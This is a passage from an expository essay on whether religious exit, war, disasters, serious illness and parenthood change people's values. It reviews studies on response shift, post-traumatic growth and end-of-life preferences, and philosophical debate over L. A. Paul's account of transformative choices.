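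The stepwise pattern did not hold for self-direction, hedonism and achievement, which former believers were more likely to endorse than people who had never been religious. Schwadel and colleagues speculate that people who have left a strict religion enjoy freedoms that others take for granted. If they are right, leaving a religion can lead people to hold some values more strongly than is typical of people who never had one.

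Former believers may never have shared other believers' values to the same degree, although the word "residue" suggests that they once did and have since lost some of them. For example, if believers rate tradition 5 on average, people who were never religious rate it 3, and believers who will later leave rate it 4, the former believers will end up exactly in the middle even if nobody's values change.

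Evidence from Hong Kong suggests that people who leave their faith differ beforehand from those who stay. *Psychological predictors of Chinese Christians' church attendance and religious steadfastness* (2015) reports that Christians who cared more about stimulation and power were more likely to leave. Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Psychological changes during faith exit* that beliefs and values may start to change long before a person leaves. Psychological symptoms then followed several courses, with some former believers doing better and others worse.

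A woman who stops calling herself a Christian at 30 may have been moving away from Christian values since she was 25. A study that compares her values just before and just after she leaves would then find little change, and might attribute this to religious residue (values that persist after people leave a religion), even though most of the change had already happened.

Van Tongeren and colleagues also report that people who left religion often kept volunteering, which is useful evidence because volunteering takes time and effort. But the science writer Emma Young points out that plenty of non-religious people volunteer too. People may see volunteering as part of who they are, whatever first led them to do it.

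### When war or disaster makes people more religious

People choose whether to join or leave a religion, which makes it hard to separate causes from effects. To find out whether hardship makes people more religious, several researchers have studied events that people don't choose, such as earthquakes, or sometimes have little control over, such as a war reaching their home.

In *War Increases Religiosity*, Henrich, Bauer and colleagues (2019) analysed surveys of 1,709 people in 71 villages in Uganda, Sierra Leone and Tajikistan, five to thirteen years after the fighting ended. They compared people from the same village, arguing that chance largely determined who suffered most. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to war raised the probability of belonging to a religious group by 6 percentage points in Uganda and Sierra Leone and by 19 points in Tajikistan.

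The result also held among people who were under 19 when the war began, which suggests it did not arise just because community leaders were both more religious and more likely to become targets. It held among people who had never moved village, too. The effect on religious membership barely shrank after accounting for other memberships, so war victims were not just joining more groups of every kind.

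However, nobody had measured these people's religiosity before the wars. The surveys also asked about membership and attendance rather than belief, and a widow may join a congregation because it helps feed her children. The Ugandan survey came closest to measuring priorities. There, the same increase in exposure made people 3 points more likely to name a religious group as their closest or most valued one. An earlier survey in northern Uganda, shortly before the conflict ended, had found no consistent link between violence and religiosity. Henrich and colleagues suggest the effect may take years to appear.

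Two studies did have measurements from before the event. In Sibley and Bulbulia (2012), in *Faith after an Earthquake*, the researchers used a New Zealand panel that had surveyed people in 2009 and again after the Christchurch earthquake of February 2011, which killed 185 people. Religious faith rose among those whom the earthquake affected and fell in the rest of the country. The effect of the earthquake is then

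(change among those affected) − (change elsewhere),

which removes any national trend, provided that faith in Christchurch would otherwise have followed the same course as elsewhere. Faith did not seem to protect people's health, so they probably weren't turning to religion because it made them physically better.

*Does armed conflict increase individuals' religiosity as a means for coping* (2022) applied the same method to Israelis before and after the 2006 Lebanon war. Religious belief and behaviour increased among those exposed to the war, especially people who had not been religious before. The exposed and unexposed groups had not diverged in this way in the years before the war, which makes it less likely that they were already following different trends.

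The broadest evidence comes from *Acts of God?* (Bentzen, 2019), which combined earthquake records with surveys from hundreds of districts around the world. Since nobody can predict earthquakes, Bentzen could compare recently hit districts with others in the same country. Church Times reports that religiosity was 7.6% higher after a recent earthquake and that the effect lasted between six and twelve years. The effect was larger in districts that earthquakes rarely hit, as one would expect if people turn to religion to cope with a shock. An earlier version (Bentzen, 2017) found that most of the change was among people who were already religious.

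That differs from the Israeli result for 2006, as does more recent evidence from Israel. *Widespread Religious and Spiritual Change Due to War* (2026) surveyed 1,278 Jewish Israeli students during the war that began in October 2023. About half said their religiosity or spirituality had changed. Roughly a quarter had become more religious and a third more spiritual, but Religion News Service's *After Oct 7 young Israelis religious and spiritual lives changed* (2025) adds that one in seven had turned away from religion. Increases were much more common in religious communities than in secular ones, according to Hebrew University's *When War Shakes Faith*.

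The students were describing their own change, so their answers have the same weakness as converts' memoirs and patients' reports of growth through illness. People in a religious community expect a crisis to strengthen faith, so a student whose faith had stayed the same might well remember it as having grown. The 2006 study is less open to that error because it compared answers from before and after the war. Even so, the one in seven who turned away from religion are a large minority.

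## How does serious illness reorder priorities?

Few people choose to become seriously ill, so research on patients is less affected by the self-selection that makes conversion hard to study. Its weakness is that most of it relies on patients' ratings of their own lives, and illness can change what patients mean by a given rating.

People with severe chronic illnesses often rate their quality of life as highly as healthy people do, and sometimes higher. Doctors, nurses and relatives tend to rate patients' quality of life lower than the patients do. Rapkin and Schwartz (2004), in *Toward a theoretical model of quality-of-life appraisal*, argue that patients may be judging their lives by different standards or caring about different things, and are not necessarily in denial.

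*Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) sets out the theory behind this argument. (Carolyn Schwartz, who studies patients' quality of life, is not Shalom Schwartz, who developed the circle of ten values.) In this theory, a change in health leads people to cope in ways that depend partly on their personality. They may compare themselves with sicker patients, for example, or set new goals. Coping can then produce a response shift, a change in what their self-ratings mean. If they still feel that life is going badly, the process continues, which is how their ratings can stay level while their health declines.

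Response shift has three parts. The examples in the table come from Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*.

| Part | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The person's standard | A man rates his back pain 5 out of 10. After the agony of a kidney stone, he rates the same back pain 3. |
| Reprioritization | The importance of different areas of life | After a car crash permanently limits a woman's movement, relationships matter more to her quality of life than physical ability. |
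| Reconceptualization | The definition of the thing rated | After a depression, a man counts exhaustion as part of his mental health. |

Only reprioritization involves a change in priorities, and even then people usually reorder areas of life, such as work and family, rather than their basic values. For example, a father who used to show his care for his children by earning money may now show it by spending time with them. He has shifted his priority from work to family, but he doesn't care about his children any more than before.

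Rapkin and Schwartz saw a circularity in the 1999 theory, which treats the reordering of goals as a cause of response shift even though a change in priorities is also part of what response shift means. They proposed looking instead at how people arrive at their ratings. Someone rating her social life decides what counts as social life, recalls some recent experiences, compares them with a standard and combines the results into a rating. Illness can affect any of these steps. She may think of visitors rather than parties, or compare herself with other patients rather than with her friends.

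Vanier and colleagues define response shift more formally, as whatever part of a change in ratings a real change in the thing measured does not explain. In simplified form,

change in rating = change in quality of life + response shift + random error.

Researchers observe only the left-hand side, and each of their methods relies on some assumption to separate the terms on the right.

### Asking patients to rate the past again

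The then-test is the most common method of measuring recalibration, a change in the standard patients use to rate themselves. Patients rate themselves before and after treatment, and at the second session they also re-rate how they were before treatment. Suppose a woman rates her fatigue 4 out of 10 before chemotherapy and 6 afterwards, but now says it was only 2 before. The rise is 2 points by her original ratings and 4 points measured from the new one, and the 2-point difference is the estimate of recalibration. The idea is that she used the same standard for both later ratings, having learned what severe fatigue feels like.

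The test also relies on her memory of how tired she was. Vanier and colleagues describe a rival explanation, in which people infer their past state from their present one and a belief about how they must have changed. If they expect a course to improve a skill and it doesn't, they may decide that they used to be worse at it. Similarly, Rapkin and Schwartz cite a study in which people who had received a new pancreas and kidney gave their earlier lives lower ratings if the transplant had succeeded. They may have learned how good life could be or exaggerated how bad it had been.

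*Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 247 people with HIV/AIDS whose new ratings of the past differed from their original ratings by more than one point out of ten. Some attributed the difference to a change in their standards, but many said their health had improved or worsened. A later change in health is no reason to revise the original rating, so some of them may have misunderstood the task. Even a perfect then-test could detect only recalibration, so it can't show whether anyone's priorities changed.

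### Inferring priorities from patterns of scores

Structural equation models look for response shift in ordinary questionnaires, without any extra questions. They treat a patient's score in each area of life as

score = intercept + loading × overall quality of life + remainder.

The loading measures how closely scores in one area, such as pain, follow overall quality of life, which the model estimates from all the scores together. Researchers interpret a change in a loading as reprioritization, or as reconceptualization if the loading changes to or from zero. If patients' pain scores rise or fall while their overall quality of life stays the same, the intercept has changed, and researchers call this recalibration.

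But a loading does not measure how much patients care about something. After a stroke, a person's social life may depend on whether they can walk to a friend's house. Scores for social life would then follow scores for physical health more closely, and the loading could rise, even if friends mattered as much as before. In *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) add that these models assume most patients shift in the same direction, so opposite changes in individual patients can cancel out.

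A study of back surgery shows that a statistical measure of importance can differ greatly from what patients care about. In *Changing values, changing outcomes*, Schwartz, Sajobi and colleagues (2013) surveyed 169 patients before an operation to relieve pressure on spinal nerves, and 68 of them six months later. They divided the patients into those whose back or leg pain had improved by a clear margin and those whose pain had not. They calculated how well each part of a general health questionnaire distinguished the two groups before and after surgery. By this measure, bodily pain and physical functioning became more important, and physical limits on work and daily activities became less important.

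Schwartz and colleagues interpret these results as changes in values. However, they had sorted the patients by how much their pain improved, so pain was bound to distinguish the groups better after surgery than before it. The same result could have appeared even if nobody's priorities had changed. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask patients whether they had come to care more about pain.

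### Naming and weighting areas of life

In the direct-weighting version of the Schedule for the Evaluation of Individual Quality of Life (SEIQoL-DW), each patient names the five areas of life that matter most to their quality of life and rates how well each is going, from 0 to 100. The patient then divides 100 points among the five areas according to their importance by adjusting the coloured segments of a disc. The overall score is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its area's share of the points.

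Suppose a teacher called Elena names work, family, health, leisure and faith. She completes the schedule soon after a cancer diagnosis and again six months later. Her ratings are the same both times, but her weights change.

| Area | Satisfaction | First weight | Points towards first score | Second weight | Points towards second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 20 | 35% | 7.0 | 10% | 2.0 |
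| Family | 90 | 25% | 22.5 | 45% | 40.5 |
| Health | 30 | 20% | 6.0 | 15% | 4.5 |
| Leisure | 50 | 10% | 5.0 | 10% | 5.0 |
| Faith | 80 | 10% | 8.0 | 20% | 16.0 |
| Total | | 100% | 48.5 | 100% | 68.0 |

Elena's score rises by 19.5 points, although no part of her life has improved, because she has moved weight from work, which is going badly, to family and faith, which are going well. Reprioritization of this kind could explain why very ill people rate their lives highly.

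However, like centred ratings of basic values, the weights have a fixed total, so a change in one forces changes in the others. Suppose Elena had only come to care less about work, and cut its weight from 35 to 10. If she divided the remaining 90 points in the same proportions as before, family would rise from 25 to about 35 and her total score would be 59.5. More than half of the improvement would therefore come from the change in work alone, and she would seem to care more about her family when she only cared less about work.

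The areas that patients name can also mislead. Sébille and colleagues point out that a patient may forget an area they mentioned last time, describe it more broadly or narrowly, or leave it out because it is no longer a problem. Conversely, the form may show no change if a man names "family" at first because he worries about providing for them and later because they are looking after him.

*Changes in quality of life in patients with advanced cancer* (2005) reports SEIQoL-DW interviews with 56 patients with metastatic cancer, 38 of whom were interviewed again after three months and 28 after six. Soon after diagnosis, most patients had a restricted range of priorities, and about half later shifted them. The shift helped patients who had named areas of life that were going badly, but not those who moved away from an area that was going well. Elena's scores follow the same logic, because moving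 weight from a low rating to a higher one raises the average and the reverse lowers it.

Half the patients were no longer in the study at six months. The sickest are the most likely to die or become too ill for an interview, and their absence alone can make a group's quality of life seem to improve. Imagine that 28 patients start with an average score of 50 and another 28 with 70, so the overall average is 60. If the first group dies and the second falls to 68, the average has risen by 8 points although no patient has improved. Comparing survivors only with their own earlier answers removes this error. But it can't show whether the patients who died had also changed their priorities, and they may have had the most reason to.

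### How common is it, and how large?

Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies that had examined 4,868 possible response shift effects. Only 793 of these effects (16%) showed response shift, although 130 of the studies (87%) detected it at least once.

The gap arises because most studies looked for response shift in many places. The average study examined about 32 effects. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 32 tests would be

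1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%.

False positives can't explain all the results, since 16% is about three times what chance would produce. Still, we can learn very little from the number of studies that found an effect.

How often researchers found changed priorities depended heavily on the method they used. The last column combines reprioritization with reconceptualization and includes some effects whose type the researchers did not state.

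| Method | Recalibration | Reprioritization or reconceptualization |
|---|---|---|
| Then-test | 39% of 1,004 effects | Cannot detect it |
| Structural equation models | 16% of 986 effects | 4% of 2,153 effects |
| Methods such as SEIQoL-DW | 44% of 9 effects | 86% of 22 effects |

Patients who name and weight their own priorities nearly always seem to change them, while statistical models of standard questionnaires hardly ever detect a change. Both results are probably misleading. Few people would name exactly the same five areas and weights several months apart, even if they stayed healthy. The models can miss changes that go in opposite directions, and they estimate importance from correlations.

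Where Sawatzky and colleagues could estimate the size of an effect, recalibration was typically 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and the other types of response shift rarely exceeded 0.15. Recalibration was about as large in people without a medical condition (median 0.23, from only 25 effects) as in people with cancer (median 0.22). *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* (2005) also reports response shift in the patients' partners, though living with a sick person may well change someone's standards. Researchers can't attribute a shift to illness if healthy people show one of the same size.

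Interviews give a better idea of what patients mean. Schick-Makaroff and colleagues combined 14 interview studies, seven of which found evidence of reprioritization. Among stem cell transplant recipients, 16 of 28 (57%) said that different things now mattered to their quality of life. Work, money, their appearance and a tidy home had become less important to them than before, while family, friends and small pleasures such as sitting in the garden had become more important. Changes were less common among stroke patients, with 13 of 46 (28%) saying something that suggested a response shift.

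Other patients had changed what they counted as health, or had perhaps always defined it narrowly. Men treated for prostate cancer readily described urinary, bowel and sexual problems when interviewers asked about them, but tended to ignore these problems when rating their general health.

All 14 studies concluded that response shift had occurred, but all were designed to find it. Ten acknowledged other possible explanations, such as patients' poor memory or wish to make a good impression. Many patients struggled to say whether their idea of a good life had changed.

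### What treatment would patients accept?

Some researchers have asked patients about choices instead of ratings. In a 1990 study, Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked 100 newly diagnosed cancer patients at a London hospital how much benefit would make them accept a harsh course of chemotherapy. They asked the same question of 100 otherwise similar people without cancer, 315 cancer doctors, and groups of general practitioners and cancer nurses. About half the patients would accept the treatment for a 1% chance of cure, compared with about a fifth of the people without cancer. The doctors and nurses also generally wanted better odds than the patients did.

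This is the result one would expect if a diagnosis made people care more about staying alive, relative to comfort. But the study compared different people, not the same people before and after a diagnosis. The hospital had also seen these patients because they were candidates for chemotherapy, so anyone who had already ruled it out was less likely to be included. The healthy controls may also have had the same priorities as the patients but failed to imagine having no other chance. If so, illness had given the patients a better understanding of the choice without changing their priorities.

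Sick people also value states of health differently from healthy people. Rapkin and Schwartz describe a study by Leslie Lenert and colleagues in which people in poor health valued a middling state almost as much as nearly normal health, while people in good health valued it almost as little as poor health. A treatment that takes someone from poor to middling health is therefore worth far more to sick people than to healthy people. Health services that use such valuations to decide which treatments to fund will get different answers depending on whom they ask. Similarly, a person who signs instructions about their care while healthy may disagree with them once ill, which raises the question of whether the earlier or later preferences should decide.

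In one of the 14 studies that Schick-Makaroff and colleagues reviewed, Elliott and colleagues found that people on dialysis at first accepted the treatment as necessary to stay alive. As their health declined, family support and not being a burden became more important to them. Some eventually decided that they could no longer live in a way that fitted their priorities, and that it was time to stop treatment and die. Because their health had also changed, the decision doesn't prove that they valued life less than before. They may always have thought that life was worth prolonging only under certain conditions.

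Doctors who follow a patient's written instructions, and designers of software that predicts patients' wishes, need to know how long those wishes last. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 24 studies that had asked the same people about their end-of-life care preferences more than once. The studies' methods differed too much to combine the results into one overall figure. But preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill people than among older adults without a serious illness, and more stable among those who had planned their care in advance. People who wanted to refuse a treatment also changed their minds less often than people who wanted to receive it. In the nine studies that examined changes in health, those changes had no consistent link with changes in preferences.

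The sickest people had the most stable preferences, which may seem odd if illness reorders priorities. Much of the reordering may happen soon after a diagnosis, before most of these studies began. Healthy people may also give less stable answers because they have thought less about the question, just as Baron and Leshner suspected that students who declared values absolute hadn't thought much about them.

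Stable averages can hide individual changes here too. NEJM Clinician describes a survey that asked 818 physicians (average age 69) which treatments they would want if they had irreversible brain damage and could no longer recognise people. They answered in 1999 and again three years later. The shares who wanted the most aggressive care (12%, then 14%) and the least aggressive care (62%, then 60%) hardly changed. But some physicians moved between groups, and those who had wanted aggressive care were the least consistent.

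These physicians were imagining brain damage, and most other studies of stability also used hypothetical scenarios and patients with diseases other than cancer, according to *The stability of treatment preferences*. A person who has never needed a ventilator can give the same answer about one for years, then change their mind when they can't breathe.

### Do people grow through illness?

Many patients say that illness changed them for the better. Psychologists call this post-traumatic growth, a positive change that comes from struggling with a crisis. Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun, who coined the term, developed a questionnaire in which people rate how much they have changed as a result of a crisis. Its 21 items cover personal strength, new possibilities, relationships, spiritual life and appreciation of life, and one is directly about changed priorities.

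To answer, a person must remember what they were like before, compare that with what they are like now, and decide how much of the difference the crisis caused. This is even harder than the then-test, which requires only the first step.

In 2009, Patricia Frazier and colleagues tested such reports by surveying students twice, eight weeks apart, about their relationships, sense of purpose and other aspects of their lives. Between the surveys, 122 of them went through a traumatic event. These students also completed the growth questionnaire, so the researchers could compare the growth they reported with the change in their survey answers. The two were mostly unrelated. Students who reported more growth had become more distressed since the first survey, whereas those whose survey answers had improved had become less distressed. Reported growth, unlike measured growth, was also associated with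 trying to see the bright side of events.

Defenders of post-traumatic growth have several replies. Eight weeks is a short time in which to rebuild one's view of life, and students' crises may be milder than cancer. Measured change is also unreliable over short periods. If a questionnaire has the same reliability and the same spread of scores both times,

reliability of the change = (reliability of each score − correlation between the scores) / (1 − correlation between the scores).

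If scores at two times each have a reliability of .85 and correlate at .75, the change between them has a reliability of only .40. If the true correlation between reported and real growth were .50, and the growth questionnaire had a reliability of .90, researchers would then observe a correlation of only about .30. Noise can therefore explain part of the poor match, but it can't easily explain why distress rose with one kind of growth and fell with the other.

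Another reply is that other people notice the growth. Jane Shakespeare-Finch and Tracey Enders found in 2008 that survivors' reports agreed with reports from people close to them. But these people, like the friends of Halama and Lačná's converts, had probably heard the survivors' own accounts.

In a 2008 study, Ransom, Sheldon and Jacobsen questioned cancer patients before and after radiotherapy and found that both real change and inaccurate memories of the past contributed to the growth patients reported. So a patient who says that cancer changed her priorities may be right about the direction of the change but wrong about its size. Frazier and colleagues' results show that such reports are a poor measure of change, but they do not show that people never change.

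### When is a new priority real?

If Elena recovers and her school offers her old job back, with the same long hours, her choice would help show whether her priorities have really changed. If she accepts and sees as little of her family as before, work may have mattered less to her only because she was too ill to do it. Her priorities would then resemble those of people who valued security more during a pandemic and less afterwards. If she turns down the job, or accepts it only with shorter hours and less pay, she is giving up something for her family that she wouldn't have before. That is good evidence of a real change, provided that she can manage the old hours and doesn't expect the cancer to return.

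A change in priorities can be both real and a way of coping. Elena may have coped with the pain of losing her work by telling herself that it never mattered much. Vanier and colleagues list response shift as a possible effect of coping, along with adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to the options they have. If Elena still turns down the job once she could have it back, her new priority is real, whatever produced it. Some people would trust the priority less because of its origin, but that concerns whether she should follow it, not whether she has it.

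If illness changes only how a patient uses a rating scale, her choices should stay the same. Someone who rates the same back pain 3 instead of 5 after a kidney stone might still pay just as much for relief. Researchers have tried to detect such shifts by asking patients to repeatedly rate the same descriptions of imaginary people's health, assuming that a change in the ratings reveals a change in standards. But in one study that Schick-Makaroff and colleagues reviewed, the ratings rose and fell without any clear pattern, and patients' comments didn't explain why.

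A stronger test would ask the same people to make the same trade-offs before and after a diagnosis, such as how much income they would give up for more time with their families, and would also follow similar people who stayed well. Researchers can't predict who will become ill, but they could add such questions to a large existing panel. The Dutch panel that Smallenbroek and Stanciu used probably included a few hundred people who developed cancer, many of whom had already reported their values while they were healthy.

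## Can people foresee or choose an experience that will change what they value?

People often know that emigrating, joining a church or having a child may change what they care about, and, unlike illness, they can choose these experiences. Most decide by imagining life afterwards and asking whether they would like it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some of the biggest choices, this method can't be rational.

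The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains the two ideas that Paul's argument combines. An epistemically transformative experience teaches people what something is like when they could not have learned it any other way. Tasting durian, a pungent fruit, does this without changing anyone's life. A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences or goals. Paul calls an experience transformative when it does both, and her main example is having a first child.

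### Why imagination may not be enough

Standard decision theory tells people to choose the option with the highest expected value. For each option,

expected value = the sum of (probability × value) over its possible outcomes.

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) considers a woman who is deciding whether to have her first child by thinking about what being a parent would be like for her. Paul accepts that a rough estimate of its value would be good enough, but concludes that she has no basis for making one. Paul compares her to Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who has learned all about colour vision from inside a black-and-white room but doesn't know what red looks like, or whether seeing it will delight or frighten her. Similarly, the woman doesn't know what it is like to love her own child, or how that love will affect her feelings about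 her work and her partner.

Without that value, Nadia can't complete the calculation. She can't rationally choose to stay childless on this basis either, because she would need to know what she would be missing. Rules for deciding under ignorance don't help. Under one such rule, maximin, people pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Nadia could apply it without knowing any probabilities, but she would still need to know how bad each outcome was.

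The change in preferences creates a separate problem. Paul describes someone who loves being child-free in a talk published with *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book. In her example, all the evidence suggests that this person would be far happier as a parent, but only because becoming one would change what they want. If they aim for the most satisfaction, they should become a parent, even though that would replace their present self with one whose values they don't share.

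Paul suggests that people can still choose such experiences by asking whether they want to discover who they will become. Nadia can answer that now, without knowing what she will discover. But curiosity seems a poor reason to create a child, who has interests of their own. The philosopher Agnes Callard also objects that a wish for discovery can't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as becoming a parent and becoming a nun, since both offer it. And Nadia would still have to judge how much of her present life to give up for the sake of discovery, since even losing a leg would teach her something.

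### Asking people who have done it

In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply that people can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. They imagine Mary reading about a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair. Entry is free, and the thousands of customers who have gone in all greatly valued the experience, so Mary should clearly go in. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know that they would hate it.

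Mary can also use mixed reports. If half of those who try durian like it and half find it nauseating, she should think she has an even chance of liking it, and whether she tries it depends on her attitude to risk. Dougherty and colleagues also argue that Paul's reasoning would rule out too many choices. A first date might eventually lead to a child, so by that reasoning someone who couldn't put a value on parenthood couldn't rationally agree to go on one.

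Other philosophers think Nadia already knows a fair amount about parenthood. She may have helped raise a much younger brother, and she probably knows what it is like to be short of sleep or money. Paul answers that if her experience with her brother was similar enough to parenthood, she has already been through the transformation.

Reports about parenthood are less uniform than those about the closet. In the research Paul cites, parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with life, and those whose children have left are about as satisfied as people who never had children. One study found that fathers were more satisfied than childless men, but mothers were no more satisfied than childless women. Nadia also can't be sure that an average applies to her. Suppose that half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refuse an epidural do. A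 woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know which figure to use.

Parents may also be poor judges of whether having children made their lives better. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) considers the objection that parents, who are reasonably glad their children exist even if their own lives are worse as a result, may confuse being glad with being better off. Harman still thinks it is generally reasonable to rely on what parents say.

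I think Dougherty and colleagues are right that testimony can fill much of the gap in Nadia's knowledge.

But even a perfectly accurate report from parents reflects parents' values. A child-free person could learn from it how they would feel after having children, but not whether they should want to become someone who feels that way.

### Which self should decide?

Richard Pettigrew argues that people should choose on behalf of all their selves, past, present and future, much as a government chooses for citizens who disagree. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives two examples of someone deciding whether to adopt a child, using numbers to represent how much the person values each possible life.

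| Case | Child-free life, valued now | Parent's life, valued now | Parent's life, valued after adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 12 | 8 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | 120 | 128 | 12 |

If the present self has a weight of w and the future self has the rest, the overall value of adopting is

w × (value now) + (1 − w) × (value after adopting).

Staying child-free has the same value whatever w, the present self's weight, is, because it wouldn't change the person's values. Pettigrew gives the present self three times the weight of the future self, so w is 0.75. The happy parent should then adopt (38 against 12 for staying child-free), although he would now rather not. The unhappy parent now wants to adopt but shouldn't (99 against 120). If he did, he would think his life was going badly but still be glad of his choice, because he would come to value the child-free life even less, at 8.

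Other weights can reverse both answers.

| Weight of the present self | Happy Parent: value of adopting (child-free: 12) | Unhappy Parent: value of adopting (child-free: 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 68 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 38 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 122 |
| 0.98 | 10 | 126 |

The happy parent should stay child-free if w, the weight on his present self, is above about 0.97, and the unhappy parent should adopt if it is above about 0.93. These thresholds are extreme because the changes in value are so large. If the happy parent would come to value parenthood at 20 instead of 128, his threshold would fall to two-thirds. He should then adopt if he weights both selves equally (14 for adopting against 12 for staying child-free), but not if he uses Pettigrew's weights (11 against 12).

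In Pettigrew's view, people should normally give each of their selves some weight, and may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them. They may give less weight to a future self who seems alien, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. Within these limits, two people with the same values and evidence can reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

The exception for abhorrent values matters a great deal for sacred commitments. A devout man may abhor the values of a future self who has abandoned God. If he gives that self no weight, the method will never lead him to choose an experience that would end his faith, however content he would be afterwards. An atheist could rule out conversion in the same way.

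Paul objects that the method treats a person's future self as a stranger whose interests they must balance against their own. The method also requires the numbers to mean the same thing before and after the change. A parent who says 128 may value life more than he used to, or may only be using the scale differently, as patients do when their standards shift during illness. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but philosophers still disagree about whether such comparisons work.

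### Small steps and half-understood values

Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that people could make these choices rationally. In a 2006 article, she described "big decisions" as ones that change a person's core beliefs and desires and are hard to undo. Someone who makes such a decision has one set of values before it and another afterwards, with no third set for judging between them. She advised people to act reasonably instead of looking for the best option, by making the change smaller and easier to reverse, as when a couple lives together before marrying.

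That is sensible advice, but some choices, such as having a child, can't be tried out first. Small steps may also change the values a person uses to judge the next step. A recruit who goes to one meeting of a militant group, then makes friends there, then runs errands for its members may find each step reasonable by the values he has at the time. He could still end up doing things he would have refused to do at the start.

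Callard thinks philosophers exaggerate the break between old and new values. In her 2018 account of aspiration, people work towards values they don't yet fully hold. Someone who wants to appreciate wine can't yet taste what experts taste, but her vague idea that there is something worth tasting gives her a provisional reason to keep learning. Similarly, people often spend years thinking and learning about parenthood before they try for a child, so the decision is one moment in a longer process.

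Callard's account describes Nadia well if she already hopes to become a loving mother, but it is less useful for someone who is happily child-free and has no such hope. A vague sense that something is worthwhile can also be wrong. If the recruit aspires to become a fearless fighter, he has the same sort of provisional reason as the wine student. The account explains how people can pursue new values rationally, but they need some other way to tell which values deserve the effort.

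### Do people expect their values to change?

People can only take a change in their values into account if they foresee it, and *The End of History Illusion* (2013) suggests that they usually don't. In it, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people. In the study of values, about 2,700 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of Schwartz's ten values. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, for example 30-year-olds' predictions for the next decade with 40-year-olds' memories of the last one. The younger group predicted less change than the older group remembered.

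People may remember changing more than they did, since research on converts and patients shows that people often misremember their earlier selves. Quoidbach and colleagues checked the size of the remembered changes in personality against an American panel that had measured the same people twice, but they had no such check for values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, that the researchers measured the size of each change but ignored its direction. Suppose everyone now rates tradition 4, and in ten years half will rate it 5 and half will rate it 3. If nobody knows which way they will go, the best prediction for each person is still 4. Looking back, they will all remember a change of one point, even though their predictions were reasonable.

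Long-running panel studies, such as the Dutch one that Leijen and colleagues used, also suggest that the average adult undergoes only modest lasting change. So Quoidbach and colleagues' study is good evidence that people expect to stay much the same, but weaker evidence that they are wrong. That expectation may be most misleading just before an unusual event.

### Predicting feelings after disability or loss

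A 2005 study by Jason Riis and colleagues examined affective forecasts, which are predictions about future feelings. The researchers gave handheld computers to 49 people on kidney dialysis and 49 similar healthy people to record their moods throughout a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, but healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to feel much worse than the patients actually felt.

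Paul Eastwick and colleagues found a similar error in 2008, when they followed students in relationships. The 26 whose relationships ended were less distressed than they had predicted. People who imagine a loss tend to concentrate on it and forget that they will still have friends, work and meals to think about. They also underestimate how well they will cope.

People are sometimes right to expect lasting unhappiness. Richard Lucas reported in 2007 that when people in German and British panel studies became disabled, their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterwards. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that some apparent forecasting errors come from the questions researchers ask. Researchers often ask people how they will feel about an event, then later ask how they feel in general. Someone who correctly predicts being miserable about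 a divorce can still report feeling good in general, which makes the prediction look wrong.

In at least one experiment, testimony was a better guide than imagination to how much people would enjoy something. Gilbert and colleagues reported in 2009 that women predicted their enjoyment of a speed date more accurately when they knew how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the same man than when they saw his photograph and profile. This finding supports Dougherty and colleagues, although a five-minute date is unlikely to change what anyone values.

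### Does parenthood change values?

Paul and the psychologist Sally Xie are studying parenthood, according to the Templeton Foundation. They hold that an event is truly transformative only if it rearranges someone's core priorities, so researchers can test whether parenthood qualifies.

In *Value change in men and women entering parenthood* (2018), Jan-Erik Lönnqvist, Sointu Leikas and Markku Verkasalo measured people's values before and after they had their first child. New mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values, such as security and tradition, but the researchers did not find the same shift in new fathers. Bardi and Goodwin describe this kind of adaptation.

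If that shift is typical, it is partly predictable. Nadia can't know what loving her child will be like, but she can learn that she will probably come to care more about security, and plan for it. She can't tell from the average how much she will change or whether the change will last.

Schwartz's questionnaires may also miss what matters most to parents. The value they call benevolence covers everyone close to a person, and most people already rate it highly. A mother could put her baby before her partner, her friends and her own life without scoring any higher. Asking parents to choose between the child's interests and those other commitments would reveal more than asking them to rate benevolence.

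### How people make transformative choices

Paul's problem would matter less if people didn't care much about what parenthood is like. The philosophers Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli tested this by asking people how they would decide whether to have a child. In *Evaluating Transformative Decisions* (2021), Chituc, Paul and Crockett repeated the test with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40, who rated six considerations from 0 to 10. The average rating for what parenthood would feel like was 8.01, below discussions with a partner (9.27), financial costs (8.95) and consistency with life goals (8.70).

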